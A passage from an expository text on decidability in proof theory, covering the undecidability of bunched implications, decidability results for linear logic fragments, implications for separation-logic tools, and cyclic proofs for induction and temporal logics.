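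| Intuitionistic propositional | Loop check, or decreasing weight | PSPACE-complete |
| K | Each new world removes a layer of boxes | PSPACE-complete |
| GL | Each boxed formula introduces at most one world per branch | PSPACE-complete |
| Relevant implication | Kripke's lemma | Complete for doubly exponential time |
| FIK | Sequents with one level of nesting | At most exponential space |
| IK4 | Kruskal's theorem and a bound on the relevant worlds | Decidable |

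### Why first-order logic is different

Gentzen's theorem gives first-order logic a cut-free calculus, but Church proved that first-order logic is undecidable. The procedure fails at its first step because the list of subformulas is infinite.

The rule for using "for all x, A(x)" on the left of a sequent substitutes a term t for x and adds A(t) to the assumptions. The subformula property holds only if A(t) counts as a subformula for every term t. If the language has a symbol 0 and a function s for "the next number", the terms include 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on. The search also has to keep the original formula, since a proof may need several instances of it, so it can keep adding new instances forever without repeating a sequent.

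Backward search can run forever even without function symbols. Suppose a company requires everyone to have a supervisor, and we want to know whether this policy is consistent. The search starts with a person a and introduces a supervisor, b. The policy also applies to b, so the search introduces c, and so on. Each person is new, so the loop check never stops the branch. The policy is consistent, since it is true in a model with one person who supervises themselves, but this search never finds that model.

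Better search strategies can handle this example, but not every example. If a program could always calculate in advance limits on the number of substitutions a proof needs and the size of the terms, it could try everything within those limits and then stop. That would decide first-order logic, which Church's theorem shows is impossible.

Restricting the formulas can make the problem decidable again. Bimbó mentions the case where every predicate has only one argument. Another case, useful for access policies, is a sequent without function symbols in which each assumption is a "for all" statement with no quantifiers inside it and the conclusion has no quantifiers. The search then only needs to substitute names that already occur in the sequent, or one arbitrary name if there are none. If the library's rules have this form and a request mentions three people and two articles, the search has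 only five names to try for each variable, and the propositional procedure can decide the resulting sequent.

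## Checking a decidability claim: bunched implications and linear logic

Even with the subformula property, there may be infinitely many sequents to search, as in relevance logic and IK4. Kripke and Piazza handled those two cases by comparing sequents, but this relied on contraction or weakening applying throughout a sequent. In the logic of bunched implications (BI) and in linear logic, these rules apply only to certain parts of a sequent. Both logics have cut-free calculi with the subformula property, but published decidability proofs for both turned out to be wrong. Two papers of 2026 showed that BI is undecidable and that the disputed fragment of linear logic is decidable.

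### Two conjunctions and two implications

Peter O'Hearn and David Pym introduced BI in 1999. It adds a second conjunction and a second implication to intuitionistic logic, and one can read its formulas as statements about a resource, such as a block of memory:

| Formula | Meaning for a resource |
|---|---|
| A ∧ B | The whole resource satisfies both A and B |
| A ∗ B | The resource divides into two parts, one satisfying A and the other B |
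| A → B | If the resource satisfies A, it also satisfies B |
| A −∗ B | Adding any separate resource that satisfies A gives one that satisfies B |

Separation logic, which is used to verify programs that change memory through pointers, takes its connectives from BI and its classical variant. Let x ↦ 3 mean that the memory is a single cell at address x containing 3. Then (x ↦ 3) ∗ (y ↦ 3) describes two separate cells, so writing to the cell at x cannot affect the cell at y. The formula (x ↦ 3) ∧ (y ↦ 3) describes one cell, with x and y as the same address. A proof about code that uses only the cell at x need not mention whatever is on the other side of the ∗, which makes it possible to verify a large program piece by piece.

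The left side of a BI sequent is a "bunch", a tree of formulas joined by commas and semicolons, and the right side is one formula. The comma stands for ∗ and the semicolon for ∧, so the comma means something different here than in LK and LJ. In the main rules below, Γ[Δ] is a bunch that contains Δ somewhere inside it.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| →R | Γ; A ⇒ B | Γ ⇒ A → B |
| −∗R | Γ, A ⇒ B | Γ ⇒ A −∗ B |
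| →L | Δ ⇒ A and Γ[B] ⇒ C | Γ[Δ; A → B] ⇒ C |
| −∗L | Δ ⇒ A and Γ[B] ⇒ C | Γ[Δ, A −∗ B] ⇒ C |
| Weakening | Γ[Δ] ⇒ C | Γ[Δ; Δ′] ⇒ C |
| Contraction | Γ[Δ; Δ] ⇒ C | Γ[Δ] ⇒ C |

Weakening and contraction apply to semicolons but not to commas. *A syntactic proof of decidability for the logic of bunched implication BI* (Ramanayake, 2016) gives an example in which p, p ⇒ p ∗ p is provable but p ⇒ p ∗ p and p, p, p ⇒ p ∗ p are not. However, contraction can copy an entire bunch, including any commas inside it.

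Cut is admissible in this calculus, and each half of BI is decidable in polynomial space on its own. *The logic of bunched implications is undecidable* (Galatos, Jipsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these facts led people to expect the combination to be decidable too.

### How one connective produces many commas

The difficulty comes from an interaction between the two halves, which Larchey-Wendling, in *The logic of Bunched Implications is undecidable, mechanized in Rocq*, isolates in a short derivation. A simplified version uses the formula F = ⊤ −∗ ((p −∗ q) → q), where ⊤ is always true. Suppose a backward search has to prove r, F ⇒ q:

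1. r, F ⇒ q (the sequent to be proved)
2. (r, F); (r, F) ⇒ q (contraction copies the whole bunch)
3. (r, F); ((p −∗ q) → q) ⇒ q (−∗L uses up the second copy; its other premise, r ⇒ ⊤, is provable)
4. r, F ⇒ p −∗ q (→L; its other premise, q ⇒ q, is initial)
5. r, F, p ⇒ q (−∗R)

Line 5 is line 1 with an extra p. Repeating the steps gives r, F, p, p ⇒ q, then a sequent with three copies of p, and so on forever. Every formula in the search is a subformula of line 1, and all the new commas come from a single occurrence of −∗.

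An ordinary loop check never stops this search, because no two of these sequents are the same. Kripke's stronger check would stop it at r, F, p, p ⇒ q, which differs from line 5 only by an extra copy of p. But that check is safe only if merging copies preserves provability, and the example of p ∗ p shows that merging copies separated by commas does not always preserve it.

### The decidability claims

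Most of the attempted proofs defined a measure of the commas and tried to show that backward search cannot increase it beyond a fixed limit. Michael Kaminski and Nissim Francez proposed such a proof in 2016, using the depth of a bunch, which is roughly the largest number of commas on any branch of its tree. They argued that the number of ∗s and −∗s in the original sequent limits the depth, because every comma comes from a rule for one of those connectives. But as Galatos and colleagues point out, contraction allows many commas to come from the same connective. Even regrouping can increase the depth. If Z is deeper than X and Y, then X, (Y, Z) is one level deeper than (X, Y), Z, although the two bunches are equivalent.

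Ramanayake used a more careful measure, called weight. The size of two bunches joined by a comma is the sum of their sizes, and the size of two joined by a semicolon is the larger of their sizes, so copying a bunch with contraction does not increase the size. The weight also counts each pair of a bunch and a formula next to it, because →L can move a formula from beside a bunch to the right of the arrow.

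This measure still fails for the search above. Suppose the list r, F, p, p, … has grown to a large size N. At line 2, the heaviest pair is the list with the q on the right, and its weight is N + 1. At line 3, −∗L has replaced one copy of the list with (p −∗ q) → q, a formula with five symbols, so one pair now has weight N + 5. Ramanayake withdrew the paper in 2026.

In 2017 Nikolaos Galatos and Peter Jipsen turned each sequent into a directed graph and counted the multiplicative symbols along its paths. This count was not supposed to rise from conclusion to premise, but the 2026 paper gives a rule application in which it rises from 1 to 2. Galatos, Jipsen and Ramanayake, three of that paper's four authors, had previously claimed that BI was decidable.

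In *Provability in BI's Sequent Calculus is Decidable*, Gheorghiu, Docherty and Pym (2021) tried to bound the depth of nesting and the lengths of the comma-separated and semicolon-separated lists. The paper now carries a notice that there is a mistake in Section 4.2, which is part of the section meant to establish these bounds.

The earliest claim, made in 2005 by Didier Galmiche, Daniel Méry and David Pym, failed for a different reason. They used tableaux, which search for a countermodel, but their system is incomplete. It cannot prove p ∧ (q ∨ r) → (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r), which is provable in BI. Even if a search in an incomplete system always stops, failing to find a proof does not show that the formula is unprovable in BI.

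In 2010, two teams independently proved that Boolean BI, which replaces the intuitionistic half of BI with classical logic, is undecidable. According to Larchey-Wendling, adding excluded middle to the bunched calculus destroys cut elimination, but a display calculus can restore it. Boolean BI was therefore already an example of an undecidable propositional logic with a cut-free calculus.

The undecidability of Boolean BI did not settle whether BI is decidable. A translation of a version of BI into Boolean BI was known, but a logic that translates into an undecidable one may still be decidable. Classical propositional logic, for example, is a decidable part of first-order logic, which is undecidable. To prove a logic undecidable, one has to translate a known undecidable problem into it.

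### Encoding tilings as formulas

Galatos and colleagues start from the tiling problem for Wang tiles, which are squares with a colour on each edge. The problem asks whether copies of the tiles in a finite set can cover an infinite quarter of the plane, without being rotated, so that touching edges match. A single tile can do this if its left and right edges match and its top and bottom edges match, but a tile with a red left edge and a blue right edge cannot be placed beside a copy of itself. In 1966 Robert Berger proved that no algorithm solves the problem for every set of tiles, because any Turing machine can be turned into a set of tiles that covers the plane if and only if the machine runs forever.

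For each set of tiles, Galatos and colleagues construct a formula that is provable in BI if and only if the tiles cannot cover the quarter-plane. A decision procedure for BI would therefore solve the tiling problem.

The construction uses −∗ to describe movement across a grid. In its models, combining two resources can have one result, several or none. A resource s satisfies A −∗ B if, whenever s is combined with a resource that satisfies A, every result satisfies B. So if s satisfies ¬(A −∗ B), combining s with some resource that satisfies A must give at least one result that doesn't satisfy B. The construction can therefore use a negated −∗ to force a new grid point to exist.

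The letters x and y mark resources that take a step right or up. Other letters record the colours at each point and whether its coordinates are even or odd. The formula has the form G −∗ p, where p is a letter that occurs nowhere else. G states that a first step to the right is possible and that every point reached from the start meets these conditions:

- The point has exactly one of the labels even-even, odd-even, odd-odd and even-odd, and exactly one tile.
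- If the label is even-even or odd-odd, some step right leads to a point with the next label. Otherwise, some step up does.
- Every step right or up either leaves the label unchanged or leads to a point with the next label and a matching tile.

Suppose BI does not prove the formula. Then the formula fails in some model, which contains a resource s where G is true. We construct the tiling from this model as follows.

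1. The second condition forces a staircase of points, starting from s: (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on.
2. Associativity fills in the rest of the grid. The point (2, 2) comes from (1, 1) by combining it first with a step right and then with a step up. Since the grouping makes no difference, there must also be a point between them that one reaches by going up first. This is (1, 2). The same argument gives every other missing point.
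3. The labels show that each new point is in the right place. A step up from (1, 1), which is odd-odd, leads to a point that is odd-odd or odd-even. If (1, 2) were odd-odd, a step right from it could not lead to (2, 2), which is even-even. So (1, 2) is odd-even.
4. Each point has exactly one tile, and the third condition ensures that neighbouring tiles match.

For the converse, suppose the tiles cover the quarter-plane. In the countermodel, the resources are finite sets of natural numbers, combined by union. The number of even elements in a set gives its first coordinate, and the number of odd elements its second. For example, {0, 3, 4} represents (2, 1). Adding 6 moves to (3, 1), but adding 4 again changes nothing, which is why the third condition must allow a step to leave the label unchanged. Each set receives the tile at its coordinates. G is then true of the empty set and p is false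 everywhere, so the formula fails.

The proof uses only ∧, ∨, ¬ and −∗, and it also covers Boolean BI and a version of BI where the order of ∗'s arguments matters. The only property of negation it uses is that A and ¬A are never true together. The corresponding logic without negation or → is decidable, so adding even this weak negation makes it undecidable.

It also follows that some unprovable formulas of BI have no finite countermodel of a kind that a program can list and check. If they all had one, a program could decide any formula by searching for a proof and a countermodel in parallel, since one of the searches would eventually succeed.

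### The counter-machine proof and its check in Rocq

Galatos and colleagues give a second proof in an appendix, using machines with counters. Larchey-Wendling adapted it and checked it in Rocq. The machine has two counters, *a* and *b*, and each instruction at a location p becomes a formula:

| Instruction at p | Formula |
|---|---|
| Add 1 to *a* and go to q | (a −∗ q) −∗ p |
| Subtract 1 from *a* and go to q | a −∗ (q −∗ p) |
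| Split into two runs, at q and at r, which must both accept | (q ∧ r) −∗ p |
| Accept if both counters are 0 | 1 −∗ p |

The constant 1 is true only of the empty resource. A sequent represents a state of the machine: the numbers of copies of a and b on the left are the values of the counters, and the formula on the right is the current location. For example, to prove Γ, (a −∗ q) −∗ p ⇒ p, it is enough to prove Γ, a ⇒ q. This step changes the location from p to q and adds one a on the left.

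The splitting instruction allows the machine to test for zero. To check that *a* is 0, the machine splits into two runs. One continues with the program, and the other reduces *b* to 0 and then accepts only if *a* is also 0. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine accepts.

A program may need the same instruction any number of times, but formulas separated by commas cannot be copied directly. The solution is to store an instruction I in the formula

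(⊤ −∗ ((I −∗ p) → p)) ∧ 1.

This is F with I in place of p, p in place of q, and "∧ 1" added. The five steps of the earlier search now produce a fresh copy of I while keeping the store. The 1 lets the proof discard the store at the end. The same copying that invalidated the decidability proofs therefore lets BI represent a running program. Since the copying works only when p is on the right, the encoding includes one store for each combination of an instruction and a location.

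Larchey-Wendling proves the converse with a model whose resources are pairs of numbers, combined by addition. A location is true of (m, n) if the machine accepts from there with m and n in its counters. All the stored instructions are true of (0, 0), so if BI proves the formula for a starting state, the machine accepts from that state.

This proof uses only −∗, →, ∧ and 1, so a designer cannot restore decidability by removing ∨ or ∗. It works whether or not the calculus includes cut. The Rocq code for the encoding is about 1,650 lines, with another 300 for the machines. Larchey-Wendling also showed that the bunched calculus with cut proves the same formulas as a much simpler system of axioms, which guards against mistakes in copying the calculus's complicated rules into Rocq. The Rocq development does not include the tiling proof.

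Unlimited nesting can also make a logic undecidable when weakening and contraction are available everywhere. Intuitionistic grammar logics have several boxes, and their axioms come from the rules of a formal grammar. For example, a rule that rewrites *a* as *bc* gives the axiom □ₐA → □_b□_cA. These logics are undecidable in general, even though Lyon's cut-free nested calculi cover them. As in IK4, the tree of worlds in a nested sequent can keep growing.

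### Linear logic and its fragments

Jean-Yves Girard introduced linear logic in 1987. In it, a proof must use each assumption exactly once, unless the assumption has the form !A, which supplies as many copies of A as needed. The multiplicative connectives include A ⊸ B, which uses up A to produce B, and A ⊗ B, which requires separate resources for A and B. The additive connectives include A & B, which requires the same resources to be enough for either formula. The operator ! and its dual, ?, are called exponentials.

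*Non-Elementary Complexities for Branching VASS, MELL, and Extensions* (Lazić and Schmitz, 2014) presents a calculus for full propositional linear logic with cut elimination and the subformula property. The logic is still undecidable, as Patrick Lincoln, John Mitchell, Andre Scedrov and Natarajan Shankar proved in 1992, again with counter machines. The instructions are stored under !, so the machine can reuse them, and & provides the splitting instruction.

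Without the exponentials, every backward step removes a connective, as in Lambek's calculi, and the decision problem is PSPACE-complete. The following table shows how small changes to a logic affect decidability.

| Logic | Provability |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative connectives only | NP-complete |
| Multiplicatives and additives | PSPACE-complete |
| Multiplicatives and exponentials (MELL) | Decidable, but no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time |
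| Full propositional linear logic | Undecidable |
| Full logic with weakening for every formula | Decidable; complete for towers of exponentials |
| Full logic with contraction for every formula | Decidable, but the time needed exceeds every primitive recursive function |
| MELL with three kinds of !, one of which allows copying | Undecidable |

Adding either structural rule to the full logic makes it decidable again. With weakening, a provable sequent stays provable when copies of a formula are added, and with contraction, it stays provable when copies are removed, as long as one remains. Sequents that differ only in how many copies of each formula they contain can then be compared, as in Kripke's method. Linear logic allows both rules only for certain formulas, which prevents such comparisons in general.

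### A faulty proof for MELL

In 2015 Katalin Bimbó published a proof that MELL is decidable. The proof compares MELL with a stronger logic that allows contraction for every formula. Kripke's method decides the stronger logic, and every sequent provable in MELL is also provable there. So if the method finds no proof of a sequent, the sequent is unprovable in MELL too. If it does find proofs, Bimbó counts how often they copy each formula marked with ! and uses these counts to limit a search in MELL.

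Straßburger (2019), in *On the Decision Problem for MELL*, found errors at every stage of the claimed decidability proof. Its argument for cut admissibility used a measure that can increase when contraction duplicates a cut, and it stated Kripke's lemma too narrowly. Both errors were easy to repair. The serious problem was that nothing guaranteed the limits on copying were high enough.

Straßburger's example, rewritten with formulas on both sides of the arrow, is

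b, !(b ⊸ (b ⊗ b)) ⇒ (b ⊗ b) ⊗ (b ⊗ b).

The example starts with one b and a rule, usable any number of times, that turns one b into two. A MELL proof has to use the rule three times to produce four copies of b. A proof in the stronger logic can instead contract four copies of b into one, without using the rule. The natural MELL proof is also valid in the stronger logic, but the search can't find it because Kripke's loop check stops the branch after one use of the rule, when there are two copies of b on the left and everything else is as before.

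In this case, one can rearrange the MELL proof to avoid that sequent, but Straßburger could not show that this is always possible. The example therefore shows a gap in the argument but does not prove that the method fails.

A quicker check also showed that something was wrong. Straßburger noticed that the same argument would apply to MELL with several kinds of !, a logic that Kaustuv Chaudhuri had proved undecidable. A small variation would even make full linear logic decidable, which is also known to be false.

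### Why MELL is decidable

The eventual proof came from the study of counters. A vector addition system has a fixed number of counters and a finite list of actions, each of which raises or lowers the counters by fixed amounts. No counter may become negative. The reachability problem is to decide whether the system can reach a given set of values. In a *branching* vector addition system, an action can also add several sets of values together, so an execution is a tree.

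Proofs in MELL have a similar structure. The rule for proving A ⊗ B divides the assumptions between its two premises, so the number of copies of each assumption in the conclusion is the sum of the numbers in the premises. In 2004 Philippe de Groote, Bruno Guillaume and Sylvain Salvati showed that provability in MELL and reachability in branching systems can each be reduced to the other, so either both are decidable or neither is. Unlike full linear logic, MELL lacks &, whose rule gives both premises the same resources, so it cannot be used to test for zero by splitting the machine.

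*Solving the Reachability Problem for Branching Vector Addition Systems* (Bizière, Leroux and Sutre, July 2026) proves that reachability in these systems is decidable. The method certifies each negative answer with an inductive invariant, which is a set that contains the starting values and that no action can leave.

One example is a system with one counter that starts at 2 and can combine any two values m and n into m + n + 1. It can reach 5 from 2 and 2, then 8 from 5 and 2. Every value it reaches is in the set {2, 5, 8, 11, …}, because the set contains the starting value and combining 2 + 3i with 2 + 3j gives 2 + 3(i + j + 1), which is also in the set. The system therefore never reaches 7.

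This set is semilinear. A linear set contains every vector you can get by starting from a fixed vector and adding vectors from a finite list, each any number of times. A semilinear set is a finite union of linear sets. A program can check whether a semilinear set is an invariant, because the conditions are statements in Presburger arithmetic, the decidable theory of addition. Bizière and colleagues prove that every unreachable target has a semilinear invariant that excludes it.

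The decision procedure runs two searches in parallel. One lists all executions and stops if it finds one that reaches the target. The other lists all semilinear sets and stops if it finds an invariant that excludes the target. Exactly one search will succeed, so the procedure always ends with the right answer.

The difficult part is proving that the invariant exists. Jérôme Leroux had already done this for ordinary systems by growing one set forwards from the start and another backwards from the target. A branching execution cannot be reversed in the same way, because reaching the target may require several starting values at once, so the new proof works only forwards. It builds a set called an attractor, which never contains the target. If one input to an execution is in the attractor and every other input is either in it or reachable, the result is also in the attractor. The attractor grows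 until it contains the starting values, and it is then an invariant.

The algorithm is simple to describe but impractical as a MELL prover. It gives no useful estimate of when either of its two searches will stop, and Lazić and Schmitz had already ruled out any running time bounded by a fixed tower of exponentials.

A September paper by the same authors, *Bridging the Gap Between Plain VASS and Branching VASS* (Bizière, Leroux and Sutre, 2026), still describes the reachability problem as open. It is an extended version of a conference paper from earlier in the year, so the statement was probably left over from before the July proof. Anyone relying on the decidability of MELL should check the latest versions of both papers.

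The September paper also contains an example of a bound that does not give an algorithm. It measures how heavily an execution branches, and shows that reachability is decidable if one fixes a limit on this measure. It also proves that each system has a limit high enough for all its reachable values. Together, these results would solve the reachability problem if a program could also calculate that limit from the system.

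### What this means for separation-logic tools

Because BI is undecidable, no prover can accept every BI formula and always halt with the right answer. This affects existing program verifiers less, because they reason about memory rather than every possible model of BI, and the 2010 results had already shown that propositional separation logic is undecidable in several memory models. Tool designers therefore had reason to use a restricted language long before 2026.

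A common choice is the symbolic heap, which combines simple facts about addresses with a list of separate pieces of memory, as in

x ≠ y ∧ (x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 4).

Symbolic heaps exclude → and −∗, and do not allow descriptions of memory to be negated. Both undecidability proofs for BI need −∗, together with → or negation, so neither applies to symbolic heaps. Decidability still requires its own proof, and Josh Berdine, Cristiano Calcagno and Peter O'Hearn gave one in 2004 for entailment between symbolic heaps with linked lists. Entailment can become undecidable when users may define their own recursive data structures.

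Infer, an analyser based on separation logic, checks millions of lines of code at Meta for errors such as null-pointer dereferences and memory leaks. The undecidability of BI does not invalidate such analyses. It matters more to someone adding −∗ to a tool's assertion language, because a proof that the tool terminates on symbolic heaps does not cover the larger language.

### Questions to ask of a decidability proof

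- What limits the size of a sequent, as well as the formulas in it? Try the rules that copy whole structures, and repeat the sequence of steps several times. Some measures increase only after the sequent has grown.
- Does the measure stay the same when formulas are reordered or regrouped? If the proof treats equivalent structures as identical, check the other rules again under that convention.
- Can a program calculate the bound from the formula? A proof that some bound exists may not provide a way to find it.
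- If the search abandons a branch early, why must there be a proof elsewhere? An argument that works with unrestricted contraction may fail without it.
- If the proof transfers a bound from another logic, could that logic have a shorter proof that avoids the steps the original logic needs?
- Would the same argument apply to a similar logic that is known to be undecidable? If so, find the step that depends on the difference between them.
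- Is the search system complete? Test it on simple laws, such as the distribution of ∧ over ∨, before examining the termination proof.
- Does the theorem cover the connectives, quantifiers and class of models that the tool uses?
- Has anyone corrected, withdrawn or machine-checked the proof? Look for notices in the latest version, since older copies and papers that cite them may still present the result as established.

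## Logics with induction, time and differential equations

A verifier often has to reason about something that can happen any number of times. A loop must never reach an error, however often it runs. A server must eventually answer each request, a pointer must lead to a list of finite length, and a car must keep its distance for as long as it drives.

First-order logic by itself cannot express statements such as "an answer arrives after some finite number of steps". The reason is that it is compact, meaning that every contradictory set of formulas has a finite subset that is already contradictory. If a first-order formula could express this statement, adding the assumptions that no answer has arrived after 0 steps, after 1 step, after 2 steps and so on would produce a contradictory set. Yet every finite subset would be consistent, since the answer could still come later. *Propositional Dynamic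 Logic has Craig Interpolation* (2025) traces most of the difficulties of dynamic logic, a logic of programs, to its repetition operator, which makes the logic non-compact.

Logics for verification therefore add rules for repetition. Such a rule can destroy the subformula property even in a calculus without cut.

### A loop and its invariant

In dynamic logic, [α]A means that A is true after every run of the program α, and α* runs α any number of times, including zero. Suppose x starts at 0 and a loop keeps adding 2. To show that x never equals 7, we have to prove

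x = 0 ⇒ [(x := x + 2)*] x ≠ 7.

The usual induction rule infers Γ ⇒ [α*]A from the premises Γ ⇒ I, I ⇒ [α]I and I ⇒ A. The formula I is an invariant, meaning that running the loop body never makes it false.

The invariant "x is even" works, because 0 is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is not even. The formula x ≠ 7 does not satisfy the premise I ⇒ [α]I, because x could be 5 before a step and 7 after it. The proof needs no cut, but someone searching backwards still has to invent "x is even", which is not part of the goal. In effect the rule has cuts built into it, since I appears on the right of one premise and on the left of another, but not in the conclusion.

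Lists cause the same problem. In separation logic, let ls(x, y) mean that a list runs from x to y. The list is either a single cell, x ↦ y, or a cell followed by a list, x ↦ z ∗ ls(z, y). An induction rule for using ls(x, y) as an assumption requires a formula C(x, y) that is true of a single cell and stays true when a cell is added at the front. *Failure of Cut-Elimination in Cyclic Proofs of Separation Logic* (Kimura, Nakazawa and colleagues, 2020) calls the rule an obstacle to mechanical proof search because the prover has to guess C.

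*Cut Elimination for a Logic with Induction and Co-induction* proves cut elimination for a calculus whose induction rule allows any formula as the invariant, and consistency follows. The result does not give a decision procedure, because the choice of invariant is still unrestricted.

### Fischer and Ladner's closure

Propositional dynamic logic (PDL) replaces assignments such as x := x + 2 with letters such as a and b, which stand for programs with no internal structure. Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner showed in the 1970s that PDL is decidable. Their proof uses a finite set of formulas slightly larger than the set of subformulas of the formula being tested.

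It has to be larger because [a*]p is true exactly when p is true now and [a*]p is still true after a. Unfolding [a*]p therefore gives p and [a][a*]p, which is longer than the original formula. The Fischer–Ladner closure of a formula contains its subformulas and everything that the following steps produce:

| Formula | What the closure adds |
|---|---|
| [α; β]A (α, then β) | [α][β]A |
| [α ∪ β]A (α or β) | [α]A and [β]A |
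| [α*]A | A and [α][α*]A |

For example, the closure of [(a; b)*]p has five formulas:

- [(a; b)*]p
- p
- [a; b][(a; b)*]p
- [a][b][(a; b)*]p
- [b][(a; b)*]p

The process stops there, because removing [b] from the last formula gives the first again. In general, the size of the closure is proportional to the length of the formula.

If a formula fails in some model and its closure contains n formulas, we can merge all worlds that agree on the closure. This gives a countermodel with at most 2ⁿ worlds, so a program can decide whether a formula is valid by checking every model up to that size. Vaughan Pratt later found a method that takes only exponential time, and Fischer and Ladner had already shown that no method can do substantially better.

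The closure also limits which invariants the prover has to try. A suitable invariant only has to describe which worlds the loop can reach, and in a merged model the closure formulas true at a world identify it. Boolean combinations of closure formulas are therefore enough. Up to equivalence there are finitely many of these, though possibly as many as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. This does not help with the loop that adds 2, because arithmetic gives its states far more structure than a finite set of formulas can describe.

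A calculus can also keep cut but allow it only on formulas from such a finite set. *Interpolation for Converse PDL* (Kloibhofer, Trucco Dalmas and Venema, 2025) uses such an analytic cut rule for PDL with programs that can run backwards. If a⁻ is the reverse of a, then p ⇒ [a]⟨a⁻⟩p is valid, because after running a, one can return to a state where p was true. This is the counterpart of p ⇒ □◇p, which needs a cut in the usual calculus for S5.

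### A premise for every number of repetitions

An infinitary rule needs no invariant. It infers Γ ⇒ [α*]A from the infinitely many premises Γ ⇒ A, Γ ⇒ [α]A, Γ ⇒ [α][α]A and so on. For the loop that adds 2, the premises amount to 0 ≠ 7, 2 ≠ 7, 4 ≠ 7 and so on. Schütte's ω-rule for arithmetic works the same way.

In PDL, it is enough to check the first 2ⁿ of the infinitely many premises. If the goal fails, it fails in a model with at most 2ⁿ worlds, and the shortest path to the failure visits no world twice, so it takes fewer than 2ⁿ repetitions. Loops over numbers have no such bound in general, so showing that every premise in the example is true requires a general reason, the obvious one being that x is always even.

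### Cyclic proofs

In the decision procedures for propositional logics, the loop check abandons a branch when a sequent repeats. A cyclic proof may instead count the branch as finished, provided that the proof has made progress between the two occurrences. Slides by Kimura, Nakazawa and Saotome (2021), for *Failure of Cut-Elimination in the Cyclic Proof System of Bunched Logic*, contain a short example. Define even and odd numbers together: 0 is even, n + 1 is odd if n is even, and n + 1 is even if n is odd. Define "number" by saying that 0 is a number and that n + 1 is a number if n is. Working backwards, we can prove that every even number is a number:

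1. even(x) ⇒ number(x): unfold even(x). Either x is 0, which is a number, or x is y + 1 with y odd. The second case leaves odd(y) ⇒ number(y + 1).
2. odd(y) ⇒ number(y + 1): by the definition of "number", it is enough to prove odd(y) ⇒ number(y).
3. odd(y) ⇒ number(y): unfold odd(y). Now y is z + 1 with z even, which leaves even(z) ⇒ number(z + 1).
4. even(z) ⇒ number(z + 1): it is enough to prove even(z) ⇒ number(z).
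5. even(z) ⇒ number(z): this is line 1 with z in place of x, so the branch loops back.

We never have to choose an invariant in the proof. But a loop is not enough for a proof, because if every loop were acceptable, every formula would be provable. To prove ⇒ p, for example, we could use contraction to get ⇒ p, p and then weakening to get back to ⇒ p.

The global trace condition excludes such loops. A trace follows one defined atom on the left of the sequents along an infinite path through the proof, and it makes progress whenever a rule unfolds that atom. The condition requires every infinite path to have, from some point on, a trace that makes progress infinitely often. The proof above has only one infinite path, and its trace runs from even(x) to odd(y) to even(z) and back to the start, with two unfoldings in each round. The loop made of contraction and weakening fails the condition because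 it never unfolds an atom.

The condition makes the proof sound by infinite descent. If line 1 were false for some x, line 3 would be false for x − 1, line 5 for x − 2, and so on forever, but natural numbers cannot decrease forever. Checking each loop separately is not enough in a proof with several loops, because a path can alternate between them. A program can check the condition by constructing one automaton that accepts all infinite paths and another that accepts the paths with a suitable trace, then testing whether the second accepts every path the first does.

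Stefano Berardi and Makoto Tatsuta showed in 2017 that, in first-order logic with inductive definitions, cyclic proofs with cut can prove strictly more than the ordinary induction rules. They also showed that both can prove the same theorems once the calculus includes arithmetic.

### Temporal logic and the μ-calculus

Linear temporal logic treats time as an infinite sequence of moments. Here □A means "always A", ◇A means "eventually A", and ○A means "A at the next moment". □A unfolds to A ∧ ○□A, and ◇A unfolds to A ∨ ○◇A.

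These unfoldings also lead to cyclic proofs. To prove □(p → ○p), p ⇒ □p, we unfold □p on the right into p and ○□p. The first is an assumption. For the second, unfolding the left side gives ○p and ○□(p → ○p). Moving to the next moment removes one ○ from each formula, which leads back to the original sequent. This loop is sound because if □p were false, p would fail at some first moment, and each round would bring that moment one step closer.

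A similar loop would "prove" ⇒ ◇p, which is not valid. The loop unfolds ◇p into p and ○◇p, drops p, moves to the next moment and returns to ⇒ ◇p. This postpones p forever, so the trace condition counts unfoldings of □ on the right and ◇ on the left, but not of □ on the left or ◇ on the right.

The modal μ-calculus, which includes PDL, generalises both operators by letting formulas define a property as the least or greatest solution of an equation. For example, ◇A is the least solution of X = A ∨ ○X, and □A is the greatest solution of X = A ∧ ○X. Because definitions can be nested, a trace may unfold several of them infinitely often, and the outermost of these determines whether the loop is acceptable.

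Several of these logics have complete cyclic systems without cut. *Propositional Dynamic Logic has Craig Interpolation* treats the "focus games" of Martin Lange and Colin Stirling as cyclic systems for linear and branching time, and Lange's later games as a cyclic system for PDL. *The failure of cut-elimination in cyclic proof for first-order logic* (2021) also lists the modal μ-calculus, its linear-time version, provability logic and Kleene algebra (the theory of regular expressions). Kimura and colleagues cite a different calculus for Kleene algebra, a sequent-style system in which cut is not admissible.

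Removing cuts from a cyclic proof is harder because the usual procedure may turn the proof into an infinite one that no longer repeats. In *Cut elimination for Cyclic Proofs*, Afshari (2024) says that procedures that directly produce cut-free cyclic proofs are rare, and gives one for modal logic with an "eventually" operator. *Cut elimination for propositional cyclic proof systems with fixed-point operators* (2023) addresses a wider range of propositional systems.

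Proof search in a cut-free cyclic calculus for these logics produces only finitely many different sequents, but checking for repeated sequents is not enough to decide validity. A repeat may complete a proof or show that the attempt has failed, depending on what the search unfolded between the two occurrences. The standard procedures therefore use automata. A formula of linear temporal logic can be translated into an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences of moments where the formula is true. The formula is valid if the automaton for its negation accepts nothing, which a program can test because the automaton has finitely many states. The μ-calculus requires automata that read infinite trees.

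| Logic | Complexity of provability | Usual decision method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete | Automata on infinite sequences |
| PDL | Complete for exponential time | Finite closure and small models |
| Modal μ-calculus | Complete for exponential time | Automata on infinite trees |

### Lists that need a lemma

Cyclic proofs appeal to designers of automatic provers because, without cut, the definitions and the goal determine the possible next steps. But Kimura and colleagues showed that, for separation logic, a search without cut cannot prove some simple facts.

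Let sl(x, y) describe a list built from the other end: it is either a single cell, x ↦ y, or a shorter list with a cell after it, sl(x, z) ∗ z ↦ y. The predicates ls and sl describe exactly the same memories. A program that appends items to the end of a list and then reads from the front may need both. With cut, there is a cyclic proof that ls implies sl:

1. ls(x, y) ⇒ sl(x, y): unfold ls(x, y). The single-cell case is immediate, which leaves x ↦ z ∗ ls(z, y) ⇒ sl(x, y).
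2. x ↦ z ∗ ls(z, y) ⇒ sl(x, y): cut on x ↦ z ∗ sl(z, y). This leaves the sequents in lines 3 and 4.
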